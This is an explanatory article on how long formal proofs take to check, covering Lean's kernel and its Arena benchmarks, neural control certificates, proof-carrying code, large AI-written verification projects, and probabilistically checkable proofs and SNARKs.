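The statement 2 + 2 = 4 then has the proof `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. To accept it, the kernel must check that both sides are the same number, which takes two uses of the second equation and one of the first. The proof that 2 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,002 is just as short, but checking it this way takes 1,000,001 uses of the two equations.

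Lean's kernel avoids this computation. Carneiro describes about 15 built-in functions on natural numbers, including addition, multiplication and division, which the kernel computes directly when their inputs are numerals. This shortcut is valid only if the definition named `Nat.add` really is addition. Carneiro's checker confirms that the definition satisfies the two equations above, but the official kernel does not check this. Carneiro calls the omission technically unsound, though exploiting it would require replacing Lean's most basic definitions, which Lean does not support.

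Functions that users define themselves have no such shortcut. The following function counts down to zero and returns "true":

```
def count : Nat → Bool
  | 0     => true
  | n + 1 => count n

theorem slow : count (2 ^ 40) = true := rfl
```

Checking `slow` takes about a trillion steps, if the kernel doesn't run out of memory first. Changing 40 to 41 doubles the work without lengthening the proof. One could also replace 2^40 with the value of a much faster-growing function. So for any limit on checking time that one can define in Lean as a function of proof length, some proof exceeds it.

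Ordinary proofs rarely come near this, partly because the kernel tries quick comparisons first. In Carneiro's account, it first checks whether the two expressions are stored at the same address or have already been found equal. It accepts any two proofs of the same statement as equal without examining them. If both sides apply the same function, it compares the inputs before unfolding the function. It unfolds a definition and tries again only if such tests fail. The order of these steps is heuristic, and a poor choice can lead to a long, unnecessary calculation. The procedure can also fail to recognize that two expressions are definitionally equal.

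### One proof, many numbers

The `decide` tactic proves statements that come with an algorithm for settling them. Take the claim that the square of a natural number below 100 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4:

```
theorem squares : ∀ x : Nat, x < 100 → x * x % 4 < 2 := by decide +kernel
```

For this kind of statement, Lean's library supplies an algorithm that tries every x below the limit. The tactic writes a proof term that amounts to "the algorithm returns true, by `rfl`", along with a library theorem which says that a statement is true if its algorithm returns true. The kernel then runs the algorithm. (Without `+kernel`, Lean first evaluates the algorithm during elaboration as well, which is slower.)

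If the limit changes, nothing in the proof changes except the digits of one number:

| Limit | Digits | Cases to try | Time at a million cases a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 100 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 1,000,000 | 1 second |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 13 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 11.6 days |

Checking every number up to a limit takes ten times as much work for each digit added to the limit. A longer proof avoids this growth. Every whole number x is either 2k or 2k + 1, so its square is either 4k² or 4(k² + k) + 1, and the remainder on division by 4 is 0 or 1. This proof has more steps, but the kernel checks it only once to cover all numbers.

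Such short sources also occur in practice. For some AI-written proofs of only 4 to 12 tokens, kernel work takes up most of the checking time.

### Proof by reflection

The kernel can finish a calculation only if it has concrete data to work with. It can evaluate 7 × 7, but it leaves x × x unchanged when x is unknown. Proof by reflection avoids this problem by calculating with descriptions of expressions.

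Suppose someone wants to prove many identities such as (x + y)(x − y) = x² − y². They write a function, `norm`, that takes the description of an expression, multiplies out the brackets, collects like terms and returns the result in a standard order. In a description, x and y are just labels, so `norm` always finishes. They then prove a general theorem that if `norm` returns the same result for two descriptions, the expressions are equal whatever numbers the labels stand for. The proof of each new identity consists of this theorem, the two descriptions and `rfl`. Szeider's Lean checker for solver certificates relies on the same kind of theorem, with "the certificate is valid" in place of "the results are the same".

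With reflection, the proof is hardly longer than the statement because it doesn't have to spell out every use of the distributive and commutative laws. But the kernel has to run `norm`, which can take longer than checking those steps. For example, a product of thirty brackets, (x1 + y1)(x2 + y2) and so on, equals the same product with the two terms in each bracket swapped. Thirty uses of the commutative law prove this, but if `norm` multiplies everything out, it produces 2^30 terms, over a billion, for each side.

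Lean's kernel has a shortcut for proofs by reflection. When it compares an expression with "true", it first tries evaluating the expression. Even so, Carneiro writes that such proofs are comparatively rare in Lean, partly because the kernel is not very efficient at running them.

### Compiled evaluation

The `native_decide` tactic proves the same kind of statement as `decide`, but runs the algorithm as compiled code. Lean also handles large solver certificates this way. Compiled code is faster because it uses the computer's built-in arithmetic and doesn't represent each intermediate result as a logical expression.

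However, the user has to trust more than the compiler. Carneiro points out that compiled code can call C functions, which Lean's logic does not describe. A programmer can also tell the compiler to run a different function from the one in the logical definition. If the definition returns "false" and the replacement returns "true", compiled evaluation proves that the function returns "true", while the kernel can prove that it returns "false". A user could then prove any statement from this contradiction.

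Carneiro therefore calls the feature "unsound by design" and left it out of the Lean4Lean checker. The omission has little effect on mathematics, since mathlib and many similar projects avoid compiled evaluation for these reasons.

### How long kernels take

The kernel accounts for a small part of the time most users spend waiting for Lean. In *Are We Fast Yet*, a January 2024 talk, Ullrich broke down the work of building mathlib from source. The kernel took 4%, the simplifier 11% and other tactics 16%. The largest item, at 45%, was typeclass inference, the search for facts such as "the real numbers form a ring" that authors leave implicit. The whole build used about five hours of processor time, so the kernel's share would have been roughly 12 minutes.

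Someone who receives finished proof terms can skip the other 96%. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of Lean checkers, measures only the checking. It runs each checker on exported proofs, text files that contain the proof terms and everything they depend on. Other developers discuss the size of these files in the thread Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*. The proof of n + succ m = succ (n + m), one of the defining properties of addition, is `rfl`, but its export has 572 lines because it includes the definitions of equality, natural numbers and addition. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists the export of the whole library at 112 million lines and 5.9 gigabytes.

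The table below comes from the Arena's listing from around the start of December 2026. The second test in the table has a 1.5-gigabyte export and comes from AI-written work on the Navier-Stokes and Euler equations, which describe how fluids move.

| Checker | mathlib | Memory for mathlib | Navier-Stokes and Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | 63 seconds | 5.0 GB | about 16 seconds |
| gruszka | 77 seconds | 2.7 GB | about 22 seconds |
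| nanoda | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB | 8.2 minutes |
| official kernel | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB | 11.2 minutes |
| kiota | 36.8 minutes | 6.3 GB | declined |
| lean4lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB | rejected |

The Arena calculates times by counting the machine instructions that each checker executes and assuming six billion a second. This makes the results less dependent on hardware but ignores any gain from running on several processors at once. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* mentions that nanoda uses four threads, so its users may wait less than 16 minutes. Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* warns against comparing results from different rounds of the benchmark, because the checkers, the tests and the version of Lean all change.

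The fastest checker needs about 1/32 of the official kernel's time. In the thread, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, explains that a separate checker can be faster because having only one job lets it use simpler data structures and manage memory more sparingly. Memory use also matters on a modest computer, since the official kernel's 9.9 gigabytes would not fit on a laptop with 8, while gruszka's 2.7 would.

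A fast checker is of little use if it accepts false proofs, so the Arena also includes 97 invalid proofs and ranks checkers first by how many they wrongly accept. The six checkers in the table accept none. Another checker, rpylean, checks mathlib in 96 seconds but accepts four invalid proofs. Lean4lean wrongly rejects seven valid tests, including the one on fluids, but these errors are inconvenient rather than dangerous. It is also a weaker second opinion than a checker written from scratch because, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

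### Size as a guide to checking time

An export stores each distinct part of a proof once, so its size is close to the shared size from the first section. For whole libraries it predicts the official kernel's time fairly well, but for some smaller tests it is useless:

| Test | Size of export | Official kernel | Seconds per megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's standard library | 557 MB | 1.85 minutes | 0.20 |
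| mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 minutes | 0.34 |
| Navier-Stokes and Euler | 1.5 GB | 11.2 minutes | 0.45 |
| grind-ring-5 | 9.9 MB | 2.18 seconds | 0.22 |
| grind-field-kernel-cancel | 2.3 MB | 25.8 seconds | 11 |
| magma-list-deep-n21 | 1.2 MB | 2.70 seconds | 2.3 |
| magma-list-deep-n36 | 1.2 MB | 35.5 seconds | 30 |
| proj-applied-struct | 0.11 MB | 14.0 seconds | 127 |

The last five belong to a group of tests for comparing the speed of checkers, so they are not typical proofs. But they show that a proof's size can be a poor predictor of its checking time. The two magma tests are the same size, and the second takes 13 times as long to check.

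The third row does not clearly show that AI-written proofs are harder to check. The test on fluids takes about 30% longer per megabyte than mathlib, but its export includes whatever the work relies on, and much of that is presumably library material that people wrote. The difference also varies with the checker, from about 100% with nanoda to almost nothing with nano-lean.

### The same proof on different checkers

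Such variation can be extreme. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* gives results for a checker that takes about as long as the official kernel on mathlib. On two small tests, the times are:

| | Official kernel | kiota |
|---|---|---|
| proj-applied-struct | 14.0 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| shift-cascade | 0.051 seconds | 1.94 seconds |

Which of the two proofs is harder to check depends on the checker. The official kernel does about 275 times as much work on the first proof as on the second, while kiota does over 300 times as much work on the second as on the first.

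No checker is best at everything. Nano-lean is the fastest on mathlib, but it takes about 2.6 seconds on a test called unfold-before-literal, which gruszka checks in 5 milliseconds. On a matrix multiplication test, gruszka is a third slower than the official kernel.

In a few cases, some checkers finish and others don't. The official kernel runs out of time on one 32-kilobyte test that kiota accepts in 2 milliseconds. The Arena counts either answer as acceptable because the test concerns a corner case that doesn't usually matter in practice. Still, an AI system that produces proofs for one checker could come to depend on that checker's shortcuts, and its proofs might then be very slow to check with any other. Running a second checker before publishing a proof would expose the problem.

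Invalid proofs can also take a long time to check. The official kernel accepts a test called loop-unfolded-once in half a second, but takes 14.2 seconds to reject its invalid counterpart of the same size. When two expressions agree, the kernel can stop at the first comparison that succeeds, but when they don't, it may have to try all the others. A user who checks many failed attempts by an AI system therefore can't assume that the kernel will reject them quickly, and needs a time limit.

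### Learned certificates for control systems

Outside proof assistants, engineers use neural networks as certificates for the safety of machines, and these raise the same problem. Let x be the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and let f(x) be the rate at which the state changes. A Lyapunov function V shows that the system settles down at a resting point, x = 0. It has to satisfy

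```
V(0) = 0
V(x) > 0             for every other x in the region
∇V(x) · f(x) < 0     for every other x in the region
```

The third line means V keeps falling as the system moves. V acts like height, and a system that always moves downhill ends up at the bottom. This holds only for starting points from which the system cannot leave the region without V rising. A barrier function B shows that a system never enters a dangerous state. In a simple version, B is at most 0 at every starting state, greater than 0 at every dangerous state, and never increases as the system moves.

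For simple systems, algebra is enough. If f(x) = −x, then V(x) = x² works because its rate of change is −2x². For more complicated systems, finding a V by hand is hard, so researchers train a neural network to serve as one. Training tests the conditions only at sample points, but a certificate must satisfy them at each of the infinitely many points in the region.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) alternates between two programs. One trains the network and a controller. The other, an SMT solver for real numbers called dReal, searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data. If it proves that none exists, the network is a valid certificate, except in a tiny area around the resting point that the solver has to leave out because V and its rate of change both approach zero there.

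Solvers of this kind typically divide the region into boxes. For each box they calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the rate of change of V. If the limit is negative, the whole box is fine, and otherwise they split it and try again. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. Consider a network with six hidden units and one output, and a solver that needs 100 divisions in each direction:

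| Quantities in the state | Numbers in the certificate | Boxes to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 37 | 100,000,000 |
| 6 | 49 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Real solvers use large boxes where they can, so they usually do better than this. But the size of the network is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. The solver could publish its final boxes as hints, like those in an LRAT file, but it would have to list every box.

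As with Lean, a better checker can greatly reduce checking time. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adapts a verifier designed for neural networks to this task and reports that it was between 40 and 10,000 times faster than dReal.

### Compact proofs of model performance

A similar question arises about a trained model's behavior. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on how accurately small transformers, the type of network behind language models, output the largest of K numbers.

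Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain procedure, given the weights of any model of this type, returns a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. The second is a run of that procedure on one model's weights. Proof by reflection has the same structure. Nearly all the work of checking is in the run, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to verify it.

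The most direct procedure tries every input and gives the model's exact accuracy. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, inputs. With K = 10, there would be more than 10^18. Shorter proofs rely on the fact that these models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can then examine only inputs that contain at most three different numbers and bound the rest, which reduces the work to on the order of 64^3, or about 262,000, cases. Still shorter proofs replace the model's weights with simpler approximations and account for the largest error this could cause.

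Gross and colleagues compared 102 such strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, because every simplification requires an allowance for error. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate understanding of the model gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was error with no recognisable pattern. Since a proof has to allow for the worst case of each such error, and these allowances compound, the final bound can be far below the model's real accuracy.

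Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, applied the method to networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network had seemed convincing, but the researchers got no meaningful bound when they tried to turn those explanations into proofs.

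## Proof-carrying code: proofs sent with a program

In proof-carrying code, theサpplier of a program sends a proof about the program along with it, and the recipient checks the proof before running any of the code. George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University developed the idea in the mid-1990s and first applied it to packet filters, small programs that users install inside an operating system to select network traffic. A faulty filter can overwrite the system's own memory. The usual protection was to check each memory access while the filter ran, which slowed it down.

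Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, replace those checks with a proof:

- The receiver publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition (what the receiver guarantees when the program starts), some axioms, and a generator, which is a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula called its verification condition. If the precondition implies this formula, the program is safe.
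- The producer, whom the receiver does not trust, runs the generator on the program, finds a proof that the precondition implies the verification condition, and attaches it.
- The receiver runs the generator again on the code that arrived, checks the proof against the result, and only then runs the program.

The receiver computes the condition independently, so the producer cannot substitute an easier one. Someone could alter the code or the proof in transit, but any altered version that passes the check is also safe.

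### From program to condition

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the operating system keeps a table with an entry for each user. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes later, a data word. Users may read both parts of their own entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not 0. When the user's program starts, register r0 holds the entry's address. Leaving out a detail about 64-bit arithmetic, the precondition is

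```
rd(r0)  and  rd(r0 + 8)  and  (if mem(r0) ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8))
```

where rd(a) and wr(a) mean that address a is safe to read or write, and mem(a) is what it contains. This program adds 1 to the data when the tag allows it:

```
1.  LDQ   r1, 0(r0)     load the tag into r1
2.  LDQ   r2, 8(r0)     load the data into r2
3.  ADDQ  r2, 1, r2     add 1 to r2
4.  BEQ   r1, 1         if r1 is 0, skip the next instruction
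5.  STQ   r2, 8(r0)     store r2 as the new data
6.  RET                 stop
```

The generator works backwards from the end. Line 6 requires nothing, and line 5 requires wr(r0 + 8). Line 4 has line 6's requirement if r1 is 0 and line 5's otherwise. For each load, the generator adds the requirement that the address is readable and replaces the register's name in the rest of the formula with the memory contents. Once a trivially true part is dropped, the verification condition is identical to the precondition, so the proof is immediate. Without line 4, the condition would include wr(r0 + 8) whatever the tag was. The precondition does not imply that, so no proof would exist.

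Working backwards through a loop would never end, so the producer supplies an invariant for each loop, a claim that holds at the start of every pass. A later example in Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* is a function that adds up the integers in a list. Its invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. The producer has to prove that the invariant is true when the program first reaches the loop, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies the required result when the loop ends.

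Proofs in the original prototype could be exponentially longer than the program, according to Yee's course notes for *CSE 227*. This can happen when two paths rejoin after a branch, because the rule for branches then includes the condition for all the later code twice. With twenty such branches in a row, the condition for the last stretch of code appears 2^20 times, or about a million. Necula's later generator avoids this by letting the producer put an invariant anywhere in the program, including where two paths meet. The generator uses the invariant there like a lemma, in place of the condition for the code that follows, and deals with that code separately, once.

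### Who pays for what

The producer finds the proof, and the receiver downloads, stores and checks it. Necula and Lee report that their theorem prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof for a packet filter, thousands of times as long as the 1 to 3 milliseconds needed to check one. A programmer sometimes had to add a fact about arithmetic, but the prover stored these facts and eventually handled most practical filters without help. None of the filters contained loops, which made them easier to handle than most programs.

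The receiver checks the proof only once, however many packets the filter later examines. If leaving out the run-time checks saves a microsecond per packet, the receiver recovers a checking time of 3 milliseconds after 3,000 packets. Necula and Lee's filters ran faster than filters written with the three established methods they used for comparison.

A receiver can also analyse incoming code without a proof from the producer, as Linux does for the small programs it accepts from users. But the receiver then has to do the search itself and trust the program that does it. Linux's analyser grew from about 7,000 lines of code in 2019 to about 18,000 in 2023.

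### Leaving out what the checker can work out

A proof written out in full repeats the same formulas many times. For example, a complete record of one use of the rule "from A and B, infer A and B together" contains the formula A, the formula B, and a proof of each. If a verification condition joins 100 requirements and the proof adds them one at a time, the second step records two requirements, the third records three, and so on up to 100, which makes 5,049 copies in total.

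These copies are unnecessary because the checker already has the formula to prove and can read A and B from it. Necula and Lee later designed an encoding that leaves out such parts. In the example, only the 99 uses of the rule and the proofs of the 100 separate requirements remain. Lean scripts leave out arguments in a similar way, but Lean restores them during elaboration, before the kernel checks the proof. With Necula and Lee's encoding, the checker restores the missing parts, so the receiver has to trust the code that does this. Checking need not take longer, because the checker has fewer formulas to read and compare.

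### Lemma extraction

Rahul and Necula also studied lemma extraction, which finds arguments that a proof repeats and states each one once as a lemma. The technique requires little extra trusted code, since the checker only has to check each lemma and store its statement. The saving depends on how long the argument is and how often it recurs.

Safety proofs contain a lot of repetition, because a program may read memory hundreds of times and each read needs an argument that its address is safe. But these arguments usually concern different addresses and registers, so a lemma that covers them all must be general, with variables in place of the addresses.

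### Oracle strings

The most compact encoding replaces the proof with a string of bits called an oracle. The checker searches for a proof itself, and wherever more than one rule could apply, it reads the oracle to determine which one to use.

Suppose a search involves 40 choices between two rules. Trying every combination could take 2^40 attempts, or about a trillion, but a string of 40 bits (five bytes) can record the correct choices. If the string is wrong, the checker cannot complete the proof and rejects the program. As with the hints in an LRAT file, a mistake in the string cannot make the checker accept a false claim.

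Necula and Rahul (2001) tested this on machine code compiled from Java programs, with proofs that the code respects Java's types. The oracles averaged 12% of the code's size and were about 30 times smaller than earlier encodings of the proofs. For 100 kilobytes of code, the receiver would therefore download an oracle of about 12 kilobytes instead of a proof of about 360. Necula's talk *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (2001) describes such compiler-written proofs as a major application of proof-carrying code, because they let a user run optimised machine code with Java's guarantees.

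An oracle's size is a good measure of how much bandwidth it takes to send, but it can be a bad guide to checking time. The oracle contains nothing for a step where only one rule applies, so a proof made up entirely of a million such steps needs no oracle, but the checker still has to carry out every step.

The receiver now has to trust a program that searches, although Necula and Rahul call their procedure simple. The method works best when the property is simple or the search has a clear direction, as with type safety. It is less suitable for a proof that depends on an inventive intermediate claim, because choosing between listed rules can't produce that claim.

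### Trusting less and proving more

All these encodings leave the generator in the trusted code. If it omitted the requirement for store instructions, an unsafe program could have a valid proof. The axioms must also be trusted. In Necula's list example, one axiom is that a nonempty list begins at a readable address, which is true only if the compiler stores lists in the expected way.

Andrew Appel and others at Princeton developed foundational proof-carrying code to remove these assumptions. Its axioms cover only logic, arithmetic and the effect of each machine instruction. Anything else the proof uses, such as a rule about lists, must be proved from those axioms. This makes proofs longer, but the part that justifies the rules is the same for every program, so a receiver can check it once and keep it.

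The receiver's own system can also be at fault, since a proof that relies on the precondition guarantees nothing if the precondition is false. Appel and Felten (2001), in *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code*, therefore also show how to reason about whether the host meets its obligations under the policy.

### AI systems as producers

For most software, proving the program correct took the producer too much work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work well because a checker rejects any invalid proof they write and they can try again.

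Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic and the company Theorem published in October 2026. The libraries already had test programs that feed them random inputs and watch for crashes. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved that 239 of these programs exit normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs are about the compiled machine code, and the kernel of Rocq (the proof assistant formerly called Coq) checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

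*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, which is 900 times as many as for seL4. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes another large project, in which AI agents copied parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and proved theorems about the copies. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio for CompCert, a C compiler that people verified by hand.

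| Project | Authors of the proofs | Lines | Lines relative to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | 200,000 | 23 per line of C |
| CompCert | People | not given | 8 per line of the compiler |
| CPython in Lean | AI agents | 613,318 | About 150 per accepted function |
| 123 libraries | Claude | 180 million | About 750,000 per test program |

The last two figures are averages, not ratios of proof to code. The CPython total includes the Lean copies of the code and work on functions that had not yet passed review. Calculating a ratio for the 123 libraries would require the number of machine instructions in the test programs.

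The table also shows that a longer proof need not establish more. The seL4 proof shows that the system does what its specification requires, while the proofs for the libraries only rule out crashes and similar failures. (Whether a specification covers what users care about is a separate question, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress.)

Working with machine code is one reason for the proof's length. Like foundational proof-carrying code, it removes the compiler from the trusted code but makes the proof larger. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar project for x86 processors, which most PCs use. Even simple programs in that project run a lot of start-up code from glibc, the standard C library. One glibc routine compares two pieces of text. The version glibc uses on the project's processor has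 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while a simpler library's version, compiled for RISC-V processors, has 14 and 4.

Anthropic's proofs cover RISC-V programs that use this simpler library. Most people run the same libraries on other processors and with glibc, so their machine code differs from the code the proofs cover. Necula and Lee's scheme prevents this mismatch because the receiver derives the condition to be proved from the code it is about to run.

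### Code-proving systems

Other AI systems prove separate statements about short programs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system built around Anthropic's Fable 5 model. One of the paper's benchmarks consists of 600 verification conditions, the kind of formula that a proof-carrying code generator produces. EasyProver proved 588 of them and showed that another 9 were false. The best earlier provers in the comparison solved 3%.

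Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test. They had an AI agent write solutions to programming puzzles in the language Rust, translated them into Lean, and had another agent write statements about them. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements, with up to 30 minutes for each. The median proof file has 104 lines and the longest has 1,167. These six are among the larger ones:

| What the theorem states | Lines of Rust | Lines of Lean translation | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of Rust |
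|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the values in a grid leaves the result unchanged | 55 | 253 | 1,167 | 21 |
| Reversing a list leaves its triangular sum unchanged | 22 | 124 | 431 | 20 |
| A sum over subsets is correct | 19 | 83 | 412 | 22 |
| Reshaping a matrix is correct | 50 | 387 | 366 | 7 |
| A sort always succeeds and keeps the list's length | 67 | 281 | 336 | 5 |
| Another sort always succeeds | 59 | 293 | 289 | 5 |

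The fifth theorem does not state that the program sorts anything, but its proof still has to show that none of the program's six loops reads outside a list or runs forever. Showing that a program cannot fail can therefore take hundreds of lines, even when the theorem is weak.

These projects publish much more about proof length than about checking time. Ganguly and colleagues report that Lean takes about 0.2 seconds to process a request during the search if the library is already loaded, but that loading the library takes tens of seconds. The final check runs separately on the complete file, so it presumably has to load the library again. If so, the length of a typical proof hardly affects how long the user waits. In 1996, Necula and Lee's receiver took only a few milliseconds to check a proof, partly because its checker needed only a short list of axioms.

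## Checking a proof without reading all of it

The checkers in the previous sections read the whole proof. A checker can read far less if the producer first rewrites the proof in a special form and the receiver accepts a tiny chance of error.

Sampling lines from an ordinary proof doesn't work. If one line in a million is wrong, a checker that looks at 100 random lines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. For sampling to work, the proof has to be rewritten so that any error spreads over a large share of its text.

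### Making errors easy to find

The simplest method of this kind applies to equations between bits. Suppose a proof is a list of n bits, and it is correct if the bits satisfy certain equations, such as

```
x1 + x4 + x7  =  1
```

where a sum is 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even. The rewritten proof is a table that gives the sum of every possible selection of the bits. One round of checking consists of two tests:

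- Pick two selections A and B at random, and let C contain the bits that are in exactly one of them. The entries for A and B must add up to the entry for C, because bits in both cancel out. If at least 10% of the table would have to change to make it a genuine table of sums, this test fails at least 10% of the time.
- Toss a coin for each equation and add up those that come up heads. The result is one equation about some selection S. If any of the original equations is false, this one is false half the time. The entry for S might be one of a few wrong ones, so the checker picks a random selection R and adds the entry for R to the entry for the bits in exactly one of R and S.

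Suppose that no list of bits satisfies all the equations. If the table is less than 10% away from a genuine one, the second test looks up the right sum at least 80% of the time, so it fails at least 40% of the time. Whether or not the table is that close, a false claim passes a round with probability at most 0.9. The probability that it passes 132 rounds, which take 660 lookups, is below one in a million.

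A computer can solve equations this simple directly, so they don't need a proof. If the equations can also include products such as x1 × x4, and a second table is added for those products, the method works for any formal proof, because the steps of any checker can be translated into such equations.

The table has 2^n entries, so for 300 bits it would have more entries than the visible universe has particles. The extra length makes the check short. Each entry combines many bits of the original, so a single wrong bit in the original changes half of the table.

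### Shorter encodings

*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) uses polynomials to spread errors with much less repetition. For example, one can treat three numbers as the values of a quadratic at 0, 1 and 2, and write down its values at the whole numbers from 0 to 99. Two different quadratics agree in at most two places, so changing any of the three numbers changes at least 98 of the 100 values.

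For any ε greater than 0, their method rewrites a proof of length N in time N^(1+ε), and a checker can then test it in time (log N)^(c/ε), for some constant c. A smaller ε makes the rewritten proof shorter but the check longer. For a proof of a trillion symbols, and taking c to be 1 for illustration, the bounds are:

| ε | Length, relative to the original | Steps to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 times | 1,600 |
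| 0.25 | 1,000 times | 2.5 million |
| 0.1 | 16 times | 10^16 |

In the last row, checking takes 10,000 times as many steps as the original proof has symbols. A high power of the logarithm of a proof's length can be large, even though the logarithm itself is always small.

The statement also has to be encoded with an error-correcting code. Otherwise, a checker that samples the statement would miss a small change to it and could accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. Reading a short statement in full avoids this, but Babai and colleagues expected self-contained statements to be long, because they include all the definitions and axioms that the theorem depends on.

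Acceptance means that, with high probability, a correct proof exists, though the rewritten proof may still contain errors. Babai and colleagues give a quick procedure for recovering any digit of the correct proof from a slightly damaged copy.

The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proof") reduces the number of bits that the checker reads to a constant, however long the proof is. The course notes *CSE 533* credit it to Arora and Safra and to Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy. In its usual form, the checker always accepts a correct proof and accepts any purported proof of a false statement with probability at most 1/2. Independent repetitions multiply the probabilities:

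| Repetitions | Chance of accepting a false statement, at most |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^30 |

Repeating the check forty times means reading forty times as many bits as checking once, however long the original proof is. The rewritten proof is longer than the original, though Radhakrishnan and Sudan describe the increase as modest in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* (2006). In later versions, an original proof of length N becomes a proof of length about N times a power of log N.

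### Sending a fingerprint of the proof

A receiver who reads only a sample of a proof saves reading time, but someone still has to store the long version where the receiver can reach any part of it. The producer must not learn in advance which positions the receiver will read, or it could write a false proof that looks correct in those places.

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) credits Kilian with a cryptographic solution. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. The producer computes a fingerprint of each entry in the rewritten proof, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. It sends this last fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, to the receiver. After that, the producer cannot change an entry without being caught.

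The receiver now picks random positions in the rewritten proof. For each one, the producer sends the entry at that position and the other fingerprints needed to recompute the final fingerprint. If the rewritten proof has 2^40 entries (about a trillion), each position requires 40 fingerprints, or 1,280 bytes.

In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, Micali removed the exchange of messages by computing the positions from the last fingerprint. The producer can then publish a single certificate that anyone can check, and every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. The saving applies to all theorems, whereas new axioms shorten the proofs of only some.

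Without a live receiver, however, a dishonest producer can keep changing a false proof until the computed positions miss its errors. An error probability of one in a million is useless here, because a computer can make a million attempts in moments. Designers often aim for about 1 in 2^128, which takes 128 repetitions if each has an error probability of 1/2. At a trillion attempts a second, a forger would need around 10^19 years.

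Modern certificates of this kind are called SNARKs, short for succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. They are called "arguments" rather than proofs because acceptable certificates for false statements exist, but finding one should take an infeasible amount of computation. Some SNARKs use elliptic curves, which make certificates a few hundred bytes long, but someone with a large quantum computer could forge them. Many of these SNARKs also need a setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge certificates.

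### zkPi

In *zkPi*, Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built the first SNARK for Lean proofs, partly for secrecy. The certificate is "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals almost nothing about the proof, so a company could show that its program is safe without publishing the design.

The producer first runs a type checker and records every inference the checker makes, storing repeated ones only once. The SNARK then shows that each recorded inference follows from earlier ones. As with the hints in an LRAT file, confirming a given inference is easier than finding it. Even so, Lean's proof that "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A" needs 300 inferences after simplification, and certifying them takes 538,892 multiplications, or about 1,800 each.

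These are some of the theorems that they certified. Each certificate is 240 bytes long:

| Theorem | Generating the certificate | Verifying it | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A" | 23 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 1.1 minutes |
| The degrees in a graph add up to an even number | 59 seconds | 0.43 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
| Pigeonhole principle | 3.9 minutes | 0.96 seconds | 11 minutes |
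| A function that removes duplicates is correct | 25 minutes | 10.9 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| A theorem about insertion sort | 49 minutes | 25.8 seconds | 5.5 hours |

One setup can serve many proofs if it allows for the largest one. The pigeonhole result covers any number of pigeons, so it avoids the exponentially long resolution proofs that solvers need for particular numbers.

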